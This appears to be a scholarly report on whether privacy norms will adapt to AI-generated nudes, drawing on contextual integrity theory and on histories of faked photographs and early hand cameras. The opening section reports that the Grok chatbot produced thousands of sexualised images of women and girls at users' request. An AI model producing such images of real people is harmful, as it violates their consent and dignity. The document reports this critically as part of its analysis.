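# What Past Imaging Technologies Reveal About How Privacy Norms Will Adapt to Generative AI

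## Privacy norms and the images in question

A privacy norm for images is a shared expectation about who may make, see or pass on a picture of someone, whether or not a law enforces it. New imaging technologies tend to unsettle these expectations because they let people do things with a stranger's likeness that nobody had thought to allow or forbid. When street cameras appeared, for example, people complained about them but mostly grew used to them. Generative AI, software that produces new pictures, text or sound from patterns in its training data, now lets anyone turn a clothed photograph of a classmate or colleague into a convincing nude. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts how users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, produce thousands of sexualised images of women and girls in December 2025. The question here is whether people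 will grow used to AI-made nudes of themselves as they did to street cameras.

One theory behind the expectation that privacy norms will adapt to generative AI is the "privacy panic cycle", in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. But a street camera records a scene that passers-by could see anyway, while a nudify tool (software that turns a picture of a clothed person into an invented nude one) produces a scene that never took place. Whether experience with street cameras applies to nudify tools depends on what people objected to.

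### Where a norm can change

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum (2019) uses "norm" to mean something like a rule, but looser. A norm may be explicit or tacit, strict or approximate, written into a statute or developed without one, and it may vary over time and between cultures. People who see someone break a norm react with surprise, shame, anger or even punishment, and those reactions are often the best evidence that the norm exists. Most adults know without being told not to ask a coworker's salary or repeat what a friend has confided about a troubled marriage.

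Norms about pictures can change through law, etiquette, individual behaviour and product design. A legislature can make it a crime to publish a certain kind of picture, or give its subject a right to sue. Etiquette changes when friends begin to expect people to ask before posting a group photograph, and think less of those who don't. Individuals can change how they protect themselves. In Nissenbaum's medical example, patients who fear that their information will leak may lie to their doctors, switch doctors repeatedly or stay away altogether. Engineers can build a rule into a product. For example, developers of image generators can filter sexual pictures out of the training data or block certain words in users' requests.

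These four don't have to change together. *Why Deepfake Porn Harms Victims Even Though It's Not Really Them* (Koplin and Bhatia, 2026) cites internet piracy, which is still widespread although everyone knows it is illegal, presumably because people expect no punishment and see no serious wrong in it. The law changed, but etiquette didn't. Behaviour can also be misleading. Ding and colleagues describe victims of synthetic nudes who retreat from online spaces for fear of harassment. A woman who takes down her photographs has adapted to the technology while still objecting to it.

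### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum set out an early form of her theory, contextual integrity, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). The theory starts by distinguishing privacy from secrecy. Hospitals, schools and friendships can't work unless information about people is shared, so a flow of information violates privacy only when it breaks the norms of its setting. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique, describes it as a dominant theory, if not the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars of privacy in law and computer science.

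Suppose a dermatologist photographs a lesion on a patient's thigh and sends the picture to the surgeon who will remove it. Nissenbaum would describe this flow by five parameters: the subject (the patient), the sender (the dermatologist), the recipient (the surgeon), the type of information (a clinical photograph) and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information is shared (in confidence, for treatment). All five fit what people expect of medicine, so sending the picture doesn't violate the patient's privacy, even though it is intimate. Now suppose a clerk at the clinic passes the same file to a newspaper. The subject and the photograph are the same, but this violates the patient's privacy because the sender, the recipient and the terms no longer fit those expectations. The photograph's sensitivity doesn't distinguish the two cases, since it is the same in both.

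In this scheme, consent is one of many possible transmission principles. Doctors may properly report an infectious disease to public health officials over the patient's objection, because containing disease is part of medicine's purpose. The scheme also explains a complaint about street cameras. Nissenbaum argues that cameras change the terms on which people are seen, because people on the street can look back at whoever is looking at them but can't look back at whoever is watching through a camera. This answers the cameras' defenders, who tend to dismiss the complaint on the grounds that passers-by can already see anyone in a public street, so a camera takes nothing from them.

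Contextual integrity is better at detecting a privacy breach than at predicting whether people will keep objecting to it. Social norms are always shifting, and *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers apply the theory to language models, points out that such an analysis relies on a snapshot of them. A new practice may also fall where no norm exists yet. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) acknowledge in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that there may then be no determinate answer to whether the practice is appropriate. They add that privacy norms are ambiguous because they can describe what people ordinarily do, prescribe what they ought to do, or do both.

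That ambiguity matters for any argument from habit. Nissenbaum begins with a presumption in favour of established norms because she believes they represent a settled compromise between many interests. She then lets a new practice overturn them if it better serves the interests of those affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. She concedes that a critic might call the settled compromise a fiction and say that practices become entrenched because they suit the powerful. If the critic is even partly right, people's familiarity with a practice is weak evidence that it is harmless.

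### Capture, circulation and fabrication

Someone can wrong the person in a picture by taking it (capture), passing it on (circulation), or making it show something that never happened (fabrication).

The philosopher Claire Benn (2025) argues in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that capturing an act on camera raises a moral question separate from the act itself. Two people may agree to have sex without agreeing to be recorded, so a hidden camera in a rented flat wrongs them even if the sex does not. It is also often right to photograph war crimes, even though the crimes themselves are wrong.

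Circulating an image requires consent separate from the consent to make it. Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which covers the online publication of intimate images, agreeing to the making of an image or showing it to somebody else does not count as consent to its publication. The dermatologist's photograph is also a problem of circulation, because the patient did not object to its being taken.

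Fabricated images fit the theory less well. Suppose a man runs a friend's holiday photograph through a nudify tool and keeps the result. She posted the photograph for her friends, and he is one of them. The subject, sender, recipient and type of information are all appropriate, and only his use of the picture is new. Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has pressed her to add use as a parameter, and she says she is increasingly persuaded, though she was thinking of company takeovers rather than fabricated images.

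Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that making a sexual deepfake wrongs its subject even in a thought experiment by the philosopher Carl Öhman, where the technology guarantees that she can never find out and no third person can ever know. Kirkpatrick holds that the maker usurps her authority over what others do with her image, much as a trespasser wrongs a householder without breaking anything, but admits to a stalemate with readers who do not share this intuition. The law professor Tsachi Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, would impose no civil liability for making such an image purely for one's own use, though he sees much to support liability if the subject learns that the image exists. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, go furthest. They call the making of these images a "new voyeurism", a way of taking a picture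 without having to be near the victim, which would treat fabricating an image almost like capturing one.

Real cases often combine the categories. A secretly filmed video posted online involves both capture and circulation, and a synthetic nude shared around a school involves both fabrication and circulation.

### Authentic and synthetic intimate images

A non-consensual intimate image is a nude or sexual image of a person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. It is authentic if it records a real event. A synthetic intimate image is a nude or sexual image of a real person that AI has generated or altered. People can consent to synthetic intimate images or make them of themselves, but the dispute is over those made without consent, so this report uses the term to mean only those unless it says otherwise.

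A synthetic image does not reveal the body under the subject's clothes. A generative model learns from a very large number of pictures how bodies, skin, light and posture usually go together. Given a clothed photograph, it fills in a plausible body for someone of that apparent build and pose, and a second run on the same photograph may well produce a different one. What the model can produce is limited by its training pictures. Ding and colleagues note that DeepNude, an early nudify app, could not produce images of men at all because its training pictures showed only women. Face-swapping works differently, since it puts the subject's face on existing footage of another person's real body.

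Koplin and Bhatia argue that sexual privacy protects particular facts about a person, and that a nudify tool has no access to those facts. Its images are convincing because most bodies are roughly alike. They still think the practice is wrong because it is disrespectful and can distort how others see the subject. They also worry that describing it as exposure feeds the fantasy the apps are selling. Benn agrees that the violation of privacy is "merely simulated" and bases the objection on consent, because the picture is still *of* the person, who is recognisable in it and whose photograph was used to make it.

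Keren-Paz takes the opposite view, arguing that if a subject is private, every statement about it is private, including false ones. He compares the subject to a gene and the possible statements to its variants. He also makes the practical argument that a court that protected only true information would force the victim to litigate whether the image resembles her, which she wants nobody to discuss. The practical argument seems stronger, because it holds even if the comparison with genes is strained.

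Keren-Paz also calls a fabricated image a "known fake" if its viewers, or at least reasonable ones, know it is fabricated. Examples include a crude composite, a cartoon, and a flawless image labeled as fake. The American statute instead defines a "digital forgery" by its appearance. The term covers intimate images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones, so it includes fakes that deceive their viewers but excludes cartoons and crude composites. The distinction between known and deceptive fakes matters more if the harm comes from deceiving viewers. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, cites a growing body of scholarship that attributes the harm mainly to making and spreading the image without consent.

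### Why many researchers avoid "revenge porn" and "deepfake porn"

The usual objection to the term "revenge porn" is that it describes one kind of case but people apply it to many. McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton (2017), in *Beyond 'Revenge Porn'*, trace the term to malicious ex-partners who post pictures taken during the relationship, and observe that the press also used it for photographs that hackers stole from celebrities, where revenge was not the motive. "Revenge" also suggests a prior offence, and Maddocks (2018), in *From Non-consensual Pornography to Image-based Sexual Abuse*, calls the term victim-blaming.

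"Porn" draws a separate complaint, which also applies to "deepfake porn". Pornography ordinarily means material that consenting adults have made, and Ding and colleagues report that activists object to the word because it falsely implies consent and legitimacy. McGlynn and Rackley, in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, warn that the word also leads some governments to think an image must be obscene, or its distributor sexually motivated, before the law can act. McGlynn and Toparlak dislike "deepfake" because the term originated with a maker of such videos, and "fake" because it implies that the harm is unreal.

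Many researchers prefer "image-based sexual abuse", an umbrella term that covers both making and sharing images, whether authentic or synthetic. Usage still varies. McGlynn and Toparlak favour "sexual digital forgeries" but write "sexually explicit deepfakes" for ease of understanding, while Benn uses "deepfake pornography" throughout.

### Acceptance, accommodation and prohibition

Disputes over a new kind of picture can end in acceptance, where people stop objecting to a practice they once resented; accommodation, where the practice continues within limits, such as blurred faces or a right to object; or prohibition, where the practice becomes punishable or widely condemned. Different uses of the same technology can lead to all three outcomes. For example, patients let doctors photograph them, a textbook may print the photograph with the face masked, and a clerk who passes it to a newspaper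 will probably lose their job.

Acceptance is the hardest of these to establish, because from outside it looks much like resignation. People may stop complaining because they no longer mind, because complaining achieved nothing, or because they have changed their habits to avoid the technology. A fall in complaints is therefore poor evidence of acceptance by itself. It would be stronger evidence if people who could object easily, and with some chance of success, did not. How common a practice is doesn't show that people accept it either, since shoplifting is common and shopkeepers still object to it.

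## Faked photographs and faked nudes, 1862–1936

Fabricated intimate images are much older than AI. Photography became public in 1839, and by about 1860 somebody in Italy was making composites that showed the Pope and leading politicians in sexual scenes. If people get used to faked nudes, there might be some sign of it in the decades that followed. But the evidence is limited, and the most famous story may be untrue.

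### How photographers made a composite

One method combined two negatives in a single print. The photographer covered part of the light-sensitive paper and exposed the rest through one negative, then covered the exposed part and exposed the remaining area through the other negative. This had been possible since the calotype, an early process based on paper negatives, according to Monopoli's *Le origini della fotografia pornografica* (2022), a doctoral thesis on early pornographic photography in Italy.

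The other method used scissors and paste. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) describes how the Paris portraitist Eugène Appert made the pictures he sold in the 1870s of atrocities supposedly committed under the Paris Commune, the city's revolutionary government of 1871. He photographed the locations, photographed actors in suitable poses, and pasted other people's heads onto the actors' bodies. The heads came from his stock of studio portraits and from pictures he took of prisoners. He then painted in smoke, blood and shadows. To sell a collage like this, a photographer would photograph it, which hid the cut edges and produced a negative that could yield any number of prints.

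The hard part was making the head fit. It had to be the right size, face the right way and catch the light from the same side as the body, and a retoucher had to disguise the join by hand. Retouchers could also work on the negative itself. Monopoli describes an Italian pornographic picture from around 1900 in which someone added a detail that was moving too fast for the camera, probably by scraping the negative. It's hard to say how long a composite took, but with this many steps it was probably hours. It also required a darkroom, some training and a usable portrait of the victim. Portrait photographers were the most likely to have all three.

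### The former queen of Naples

Maria Sophia of Bavaria was 19 when the army of Piedmont-Sardinia besieged her and her husband, Francis II of Naples, in the fortress of Gaeta. She nursed the soldiers and shared her food with them, and royalists came to revere her. After their defeat in February 1861 the couple went into exile in Rome, which the Pope still ruled and the new Kingdom of Italy wanted.

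The usual account, which Leonardi presents as fact in *Lens on Women and Politics*, is that obscene photographs of Maria Sophia then appeared in Rome in 1862. They showed her naked and masturbating, surrounded by cardinals, papal guards and the Pope. Pro-Piedmontese agitators had allegedly commissioned these photomontages to destroy her reputation. A forger would have had plenty of material, because Maria Sophia readily let photographers reproduce her likeness, and buyers could find pictures of her dressed as a sailor, a nun or an artilleryman.

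Papal police arrested a photographer, Costanza Vaccari Diotallevi, on 6 March 1862. An underground nationalist group called the Roman National Committee later published a summary of her trial, which describes her as gravely suspected of making the pictures. But Monopoli gives another reason for the arrest. A week earlier, police had searched the home of one of the committee's leaders and found notes between Costanza and the commander of the French troops in Rome. She had become the commander's lover while trying to free her husband, whom the papal army had jailed and expelled for marrying without its permission. Two days after her arrest, she offered to name nationalists and disloyal papal officials in return for money and immunity for herself and her husband. She didn't mention any photomontages until 21 March.

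Diego Mormorio, who wrote a book about the affair, thinks the pictures never existed. Costanza described the poses and setting of four of them in detail, yet the trial papers contain no photographs, and none of the surviving nudes of Maria Sophia matches her descriptions. She said an unnamed cap-maker had posed for the body, but the prosecutor never tried to find the woman. The one supporting witness confirmed only that Costanza kept a camera in her room. Another scholar, Marina Miraglia, reported that a museum in Rome holds lithographs that do fit the descriptions, but Monopoli could not confirm that they are there or that they date from 1862. Mormorio's case is methodical but inconclusive, because obscene exhibits could easily have gone missing from a court file.

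If Mormorio is right that the photomontages were invented, the story would have been propaganda against the nationalists rather than nationalist propaganda against a royalist heroine. It let the papal side accuse the nationalists of spreading pornography. That accusation could have hurt them only if the public already thought it shameful to fake a nude of a woman, or at least of a queen.

The aftermath is better documented. On 22 May 1862 the papal authorities closed the Diotallevi family's studio over its obscene composites of public figures. The scandal also led to later fakes, and the surviving nudes of Maria Sophia are probably among them. Mormorio reproduces one from about 1890.

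Surviving composites of men from around 1860 show Pope Pius IX with a nun, the general Giuseppe Garibaldi with a woman, and the statesman Cavour in an obscene joke involving a dinner plate. Monopoli places them in a tradition of sexual satire against rulers and clergy that goes back to the sixteenth century. Few viewers can have believed that Cavour posed for such a picture, so viewers probably knew the pictures were fake, but the authorities in Rome do not seem to have excused them for that reason.

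### Society women and the bill of 1888

The American cases involve women who were not public figures, and the motive was profit rather than politics. In 1888 a New York photographer named Le Grange Brown was accused of showing and selling pictures of "undraped women" in local saloons. According to an article in The Conversation, he had photographed hundreds of young society women at social events, then pasted their heads onto pictures of naked bodies. It is unclear whether he was convicted.

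The same year, a member of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to "protect ladies". The debate behind it arose partly from Brown's case and partly because companies were using a photograph of Frances Cleveland, the president's wife, to sell medicines and tobacco without her permission. The companies had circulated a real portrait, while Brown had allegedly fabricated nudes. The bill fitted Cleveland's complaint better, since it would have prohibited anyone from using a woman's portrait for advertising or trade without her written consent. Brown might have fallen under it because he was selling his pictures, but a man who made a composite for himself or to frighten its subject probably would not. Groups of professional photographers fought the bill vehemently, and it did not pass.

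Women were left to protect themselves. In 1890 the *Ladies' Home Journal* assured its readers that most professional photographers were honourable, but advised them to know the standing of any man who would hold a negative of them, because he could cause them "great mortification by using it for base purposes". This advice was sensible while the likely forger was the photographer, but it helped less against a stranger who had bought or borrowed a print.

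Reports soon appear of strangers trying to make money from fake photographs. Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* cites an 1891 report from Chicago about the arrest of a "gang of scamps" for selling fake nudes of high-society women, and a 1905 report about a gang that threatened to circulate "indecent trick photographs" unless its victims paid. The details are uncertain because each case rests on a line or two from a single newspaper, and nineteenth-century crime reporting was unreliable. Pessimists Archive also has a reason to find precedents, since it collects past alarms about new technology to make present ones look familiar. Still, both reports treat the makers as criminals.

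Blackmail differs from the other cases because a blackmailer needs the victim to fear what other people will think, whereas a seller needs customers who enjoy the picture and may not care whether it is real. The gang evidently expected its victims to pay even though it was no secret by 1905 that photographs could be faked. Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912* quotes the *New-York Tribune* as declaring in 1897 that photographs "are made to lie with great frequency and facility".

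### The president's handshake and the Senate bill of 1912

Congress took up faked photographs again because of souvenir pictures sold in Washington in 1911, which showed visitors with President William Howard Taft, whom they had never met. A United States attorney ordered the sales to stop, and the White House refused one photographer's appeal for its approval.

The Dominion's *Faked Photographs* (1912), which the New Zealand paper took from the *Daily Telegraph*'s Washington correspondent, supports this account. It describes postcards of tourists shaking Taft's hand in the White House parlour, which were especially popular with newly married couples. The correspondent adds that the Supreme Court had recently made a person's photograph his or her own property. That can't have been the whole truth, because the bill that followed would then have been unnecessary, and Pessimists Archive notes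 that the souvenirs broke no law. The same report describes a composite of Theodore Roosevelt, the former president, chatting with the driver of a coal wagon. Roosevelt objected only to the fabrication. He said he didn't mind appearing in so democratic a scene but insisted that it had never happened, and the sales ended.

The souvenirs began to look less harmless in 1912, when a fugitive wanted for people trafficking turned out to have a picture of himself with Taft, which he had reportedly used to win his victims' trust. The Justice Department drafted a bill, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced it on 29 July. Lodge had reportedly come across a photograph of himself with someone he had never met.

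The bill would have made it a crime to create, sell, publish or display any "fraudulent or untrue photograph, or picture purporting to be a photograph" unless the person it showed had agreed beforehand. The penalty would have been up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000 (about $31,800 today).

The bill was very broad, covering men as well as women and innocent scenes as well as obscene ones. A person could have broken it without selling anything, simply by making a composite or showing one to a friend. It would even have criminalised the purely private fakes that Keren-Paz would exempt from civil liability. The quoted wording doesn't exempt pictures that everyone knows are jokes. Pessimists Archive points out that the bill would now apply to anyone who erased an object from a group photograph without asking everyone in it. The bill would also have outlawed fake nudes, including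 AI-generated ones, since they purport to be photographs.

A newspaper in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, welcomed the bill the next day and called for "national and state laws" against "photographic crimes". The magazine *American Photography* called the bill "indefensible" and warned that it would expose photographers and publishers to "blackmailing suits", presumably from people claiming they had never given permission. The Senate apparently never voted on it. Taft lost the election that November. Freethink shows that by 7 March 1913, a newspaper was reporting fake photographs of people with his successor, Woodrow Wilson.

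Pessimists Archive concludes that Congress could have banned fake nudes over a century ago, but that the bill was too broad and aimed at speculative harms. The objection in *American Photography* gives this some support, since a narrower bill would have exposed fewer photographers to lawsuits. But one trade magazine's objection doesn't show why the Senate failed to act. Most bills in Congress die without a vote, whether broad or narrow. And if the story of the trafficker is true, not all of the harms were speculative.

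The 1888 bill makes the explanation look even weaker, because it was much narrower and also failed. It protected only women, applied only to advertising and trade, and set a simple test of whether there was written consent. The photographic trade opposed both bills, since it would have borne their cost. Breadth may have made the 1912 bill easier to attack, but there is no good evidence that a narrow one would have passed.

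Little of the debate concerned women. According to Pessimists Archive, the bill's defenders talked about the president and didn't mention the Chicago and blackmail cases, which were the best argument for a law against faked photographs.

### The *Evening Graphic* and the plot of 1936

Newspapers also faked pictures, but in their case a norm against it did develop. Illustrated papers in the 1880s and 1890s altered photographs so routinely that the editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that "everybody fakes". The historian Andie Tucher, whose work the Cardiff University essay draws on, argues that photographers responded by debating what to allow, and that rules against manipulation became part of the professional identity of what was later called photojournalism.

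Those rules didn't bind everyone. In the 1920s and 1930s the *New York Evening Graphic*, a tabloid, illustrated scandals with what it called "composographs". Its staff posed actors against staged backgrounds, added faces from stock photographs of the people in the story, and presented the result as genuine. The pictures often showed women in sexualised scenes, and the paper got the nickname "the Pornographic".

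The *Graphic* broke the photojournalists' norm because it misled its readers. A norm against misleading readers is different from one that protects the woman in the picture. A paper could have satisfied the photojournalists by printing "composite" under the image and still shown her on news-stands in a scene she never took part in.

The last case in this period is a 1936 plot to blackmail opera stars, apparently with faked pictures. Pessimists Archive mentions it only briefly. If the report is accurate, blackmailers still thought the kind of threat made in 1905 was worth making thirty years later, after a decade of composographs.

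### Why no lasting rule emerged

None of these cases suggests that people came to accept faked nudes. Police in Rome and Chicago treated the makers as offenders, and the American press called them scamps and blackmailers. But the cases led to no law specifically against fabricating a picture of someone, and a civil claim for putting a person in a false light did not exist until decades later.

One reason is that other laws already covered the worst cases. A gang that demanded money was committing blackmail whether its photographs were real or fake, and a man who sold nudes in a saloon could face trouble over obscenity. Obscenity laws had little to do with the person pictured, as Italy's example shows. In an article in *Virtual Sex*, edited by Asman, Maina and Malaspina (2025), Monopoli quotes an 1865 circular in which the interior minister complained that obscene photographs corrupted the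 young. A 1910 draft law, which never passed, would have punished people for making or selling obscene photographs, without distinguishing between a model who had posed and a woman whose head someone had pasted onto the model's body.

Faked nudes also seem to have been rare. The cases here number about half a dozen in 74 years, one of them doubtful. Each composite took skilled work, and the maker was often someone the police could find, such as a photographer with a studio or a gang with stock to sell. Legislators had little reason to write a special law for so few offenders. But newspaper stories probably undercount the cases, because women who found themselves in such pictures had good reason to keep quiet and successful blackmail went unreported.

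Rarity also can't explain what happened in 1912, though it may well be why nobody in Congress took up the cause of the women in Chicago. Fake photographs with Taft were common enough to be a tourist trade, the victim was the president, and the Justice Department had already drafted the law. The souvenir-sellers were easy to find, and they were back in business within days of Wilson's inauguration.

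## Hand cameras and the manners of the snapshot, 1888–1910

Faked nudes stayed rare partly because they took skill to make. The hand cameras of the 1880s required almost no skill, and within a few years amateurs were photographing strangers in streets, on trains and on beaches. Because these pictures were real, people objected to their being taken and circulated rather than to fakery. Few people today mind appearing in the background of a stranger's snapshot, so the hand camera is one of the better examples supporting the view that people get used to new imaging technologies.

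### What the Kodak changed

In the 1860s a photographer working outdoors had to take a darkroom along. According to *Early Street Photography*, an essay that relies on the historian Bill Jay, the photographer set up a tent, coated a glass plate with wet chemicals, made a long exposure and developed the plate immediately. The subject had to keep still throughout. Ryan Calo, a law professor interviewed for Smithsonian magazine's *The Invention of the "Snapshot" Changed the Way We Viewed the World*, points out that sitters in those days had to cooperate as well as consent.

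Dry plates, which spread in the late 1870s, did away with most of this work. Photographers no longer had to coat and develop each plate on the spot, exposures became far shorter, and cameras shrank. So dry plates, rather than the Kodak, first made it easy to photograph people unawares. *Early Street Photography* recounts a newspaper story from 1881 about a young woman at the beach whose bathing suit slipped off her shoulder when a wave knocked her down. As she pulled up the strap, she heard a click and threw the photographer's camera into the sea. The *New York Times* published "The Camera Epidemic" in 1884, four years before the first Kodak.

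The Kodak let people who knew nothing about photography use a hand camera. George Eastman of Rochester, New York, put it on sale in 1888 for $25, a price the comfortable middle class could afford. The box weighed less than two pounds and came loaded with film for 100 pictures. The Public Domain Review's *Kodak No.1 Circular Snapshots* lists the three things a user had to do: turn a key to wind on the film, pull a string to set the shutter, and press a button. The camera needed no tripod or focusing and had no viewfinder. The owner only had to point it, so the person being photographed presumably had less warning than a tripod would have given.

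When the film ran out, the owner posted the whole camera to Rochester with $10. Workers there developed and printed the pictures, reloaded the camera and sent it back. American Heritage's *1888 One Hundred Years Ago* quotes Eastman's description of the system, which separated the "mere mechanical act" of taking a photograph from the chemical work of developing and printing it. Strangers at the factory therefore saw every customer's photographs. Another American Heritage article mentions that the company copied some of Eastman's favourites for its own files. The people in those pictures probably never knew.

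### Did a third of Americans take up photography?

Historians and journalists repeat conflicting sales figures for these years. The Saturday Evening Post's *Vintage Advertising* (2021) puts first-year sales at 2,500, while others put them at more than 5,000. According to EBSCO's *Kodak Introduces Brownie Cameras*, the company had sold 100,000 Kodaks by the mid-1890s, half of them in Europe. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Kodak and the Rise of Amateur Photography* cites a photography journal's 1898 estimate that amateurs owned over 1.5 million roll-film cameras, which looks high even allowing for other manufacturers.

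Eastman brought out the Brownie, a $1 cardboard camera for children, in 1900. Most estimates of first-year sales fall between 100,000 and 150,000, and EBSCO gives almost 250,000 by the end of 1901. PetaPixel's *How the Kodak Brownie Changed Privacy Rights Forever* claims more than 1.5 million in the first year, which is hard to believe given the other figures.

Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight* reports that by 1905 Eastman's company had sold 1.2 million cameras and persuaded nearly a third of the American population to take up photography. A third of the country's roughly 84 million people would be 28 million, or more than 20 photographers for every camera the company had sold anywhere in the world. The magazine's article on the snapshot instead reports that a third of American *households* owned a camera by then. That would be roughly six million households,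 still five times the number of cameras. The Saturday Evening Post's figure of 10 million cameras sold by 1905 would be enough for those households, but the company would have had to sell cameras more than ten times as fast as it sold Brownies in their first two years.

The claim about a third of the population is almost certainly wrong, and may be a garbled version of the claim about households. If the figure of 1.2 million is about right, no more than one American household in 15 had bought one of Eastman's cameras by 1905. Other companies sold cameras too, and families shared them, but most people who appeared in a stranger's snapshot probably couldn't have taken one in return.

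### The "Kodak fiend"

Newspapers called the new amateur photographers "Kodak fiends". In December 1890 the *Hawaiian Gazette*'s "The Kodak Fiend" told readers that the fiend had caught them chatting at the post office and passed the picture around "to be laughed at by friend and foe alike". It advised them to keep cool, stand up straight and look kindly, since they would be better for it whether or not anyone took their picture. The *Hartford Courant* warned that a sedate citizen who indulged in any "hilariousness" might find the photograph circulating among his Sunday school pupils. These writers were at least half joking, and the harm they described was looking silly.

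Women had a more serious complaint. History News Network's *Privacy Was Doomed by Imagining it as Property* describes advertisements that likened photography to hunting and often showed men taking "shots" of women who hadn't noticed. It also quotes the *New York Times* in 1889, which wrote that an amateur whom a young lady has refused may try to photograph her "when she is not on guard just out of spite". That man knows she objects, so unsettled etiquette doesn't excuse him. The historian Robert Mensel, quoted in the same article, writes that many people felt "a profound sense of exposure and violation" at being photographed, or at finding their pictures on sale in shops or used in advertisements.

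Some places banned the cameras. In July 1891 James Bradley, the founder of Asbury Park, a seaside resort in New Jersey, forbade Kodaks on the beach and told the police to arrest anyone taking snapshots. According to the American Journal of Photography's *No Kodaks There*, women greeted the order with "shrieks of joy". Many had given up bathing for fear that photographs of their legs would end up in somebody's album, and young men had been using such snapshots to discuss the women "in a most improper manner". The article suggests that Bradley was trying to placate the women, who were furious with him for making them wear stockings in the water. It is unclear whether the police arrested anyone. *Camera fiends*, a blog post on the craze, mentions a notice against Kodaks at another beach resort and a temporary ban at the Washington Monument.

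Other people turned to violence. Smithsonian magazine reports that young men in Britain formed a "Vigilance Association" to thrash "cads with cameras" who photographed women coming out of the sea, and that women on an American train tried to smash a voyeur's Kodak. The wealthy Reginald Vanderbilt horsewhipped a man he accused of photographing him without permission. Some of these stories may be exaggerated, but the people who told them plainly expected readers to side with the attackers. So did an 1885 publication, quoted in *Early Street Photography*, that recommended putting "a brick through his camera" on mere suspicion. Photographers took the danger seriously enough that some writers urged them to carry weapons or pool their money for guards.

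### Rules for well-behaved amateurs

The British magazine *The Amateur Photographer* tried to improve photographers' manners by publishing six rules, which *Early Street Photography* reprints. The first was not to photograph a man in circumstances in which you wouldn't like to be photographed yourself. The second prohibited photographing public figures travelling incognito, people with deformities, people who had just had an accident, and anyone who showed a dislike of being photographed. The third ruled out tricks to stop a person noticing the camera if he would probably resent it. The fourth was that bad taste was inexcusable even if the subject didn't know about the photograph, and the fifth prohibited practical jokes. The last was a reminder that photographers' misdeeds would count against "the brotherhood in general" even if they got away with them.

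None of the rules requires the photographer to ask first. They let him guess what his subject would want and leave her to object, which she can do only if she has seen the camera. The third and fourth rules partly address this problem, but a photographer who wanted the picture was a poor judge of whether its subject would resent it.

The final rule appeals to self-interest, and British photographers had reason to worry about their reputation. The notes to Nead's *Animating the Everyday* (2004), a study of photography and film in London around 1900, cite letters to two national newspapers in 1895 that called for a new law, and an 1899 article in the *British Journal of Photography* that appealed to photographers' sense of decorum. Photographers may have seen good manners as a way to prevent legislation.

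It isn't clear that the rules worked. In 1900 the *Ladies' Home Journal*, quoted in Lake's *Kodak Camera* (2019), observed that the manners of the "kodaker" had fallen behind the camera. The journal thought some people found it hard to understand that others had a strong prejudice against being snapped by strangers. In 1902 *The Amateur Photographer* published advice that is hard to reconcile with its own third rule. It told readers who wanted pictures of slums to dress plainly, so that the residents wouldn't notice them and spoil the scene.

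### Who photographed whom

That advice appears in *The picturesque slum* (2021), a working paper on British amateurs between 1880 and 1920. Serious amateurs were mostly men, and they liked to photograph working-class people as examples of a "type", such as the street boy, the coal-heaver or the flower-girl. A reviewer in *The Amateur Photographer* complained in 1887 that "respectable people are unpictorial". Another writer that year warned readers not to feel flattered if an amateur thought they would make a good picture, because the attraction was probably a ragged hat or an unwashed face. Paul Martin, one of the first documentary photographers of the British seaside, used a disguised camera called the Facile to photograph working-class holidaymakers without their knowledge at resorts such as Hastings and Yarmouth. PetaPixel's *Rare Photos Show British Victorians Letting Their Hair Down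 at the Beach* (2025) reproduces some of these charming pictures.

Harry Wanless, who wrote the 1902 article, had his own complaint. When he was about to photograph some dirty children playing in a Scarborough alley, their mother would see him and hurry them indoors. A little later they would reappear with clean pinafores, washed faces and combed hair, and she would proudly line them up across the alley for him. She was willing to have her children photographed but objected to a stranger deciding that they should look poor in the picture, and because she had seen the camera in time, she could change how they looked.

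Joel Benton's comic poem *The Kodak Fiend*, published in Century Magazine in 1894, makes a similar complaint in an imitation of Black American dialect. The speaker tells 'Lias to stay indoors because the fiend doesn't care whether people are clean and will photograph them in their rags. The fiend had already photographed the family's shanty while the speaker was out. The poem is a caricature rather than testimony, but Benton evidently expected his readers to recognise a poor family's shame at a stranger's picture of their home.

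Eastman's advertisements showed women and children using the camera, partly to prove how easy it was. *Early Street Photography* notes that the number of women photographing strangers, including those who took indiscreet pictures, grew over time.

### How the objections faded

Nobody seems to have counted the complaints about hand cameras, so it is hard to say when they declined, but they certainly continued after the initial shock. President Theodore Roosevelt showed impatience when he caught people planning to "Kodak him". In 1904 Alton Parker, a judge seeking the Democratic nomination for president, still insisted on his right to put his hands in his pockets without fear of "some fellow with a camera".

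A drop in newspaper complaints would also be ambiguous, because newspapers had begun buying the kind of pictures they once complained about. By the time they could print photographs cheaply, they were paying twice as much for candid pictures of famous people as for studio portraits. Some of the resentment also moved to the courts. *The Known Citizen* (Igo, 2018) links the outrage over candid photographs to a series of "right to privacy" suits by women whose pictures companies had used to advertise flour or soap.

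Still, much of what had seemed outrageous in 1890 became ordinary. People got used to cameras in the street, at parties and on holiday, and began to arrange weddings and birthday dinners with the photographs in mind. By about 1902 wealthy young Americans were playing "snapshooting", a kind of tag in which one person chased the others with a camera. A well-known photograph shows Franklin Roosevelt, aged 20, laughing and hiding behind a female relative.

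Other practices are still rude, such as photographing an injured stranger or continuing to photograph someone who has asked you to stop. *The Amateur Photographer* is still debating its second rule, in an article on Magzter, a digital newsstand, about whether it is ever acceptable to photograph children, the vulnerable or the homeless. One contributor says that children are the best subjects.

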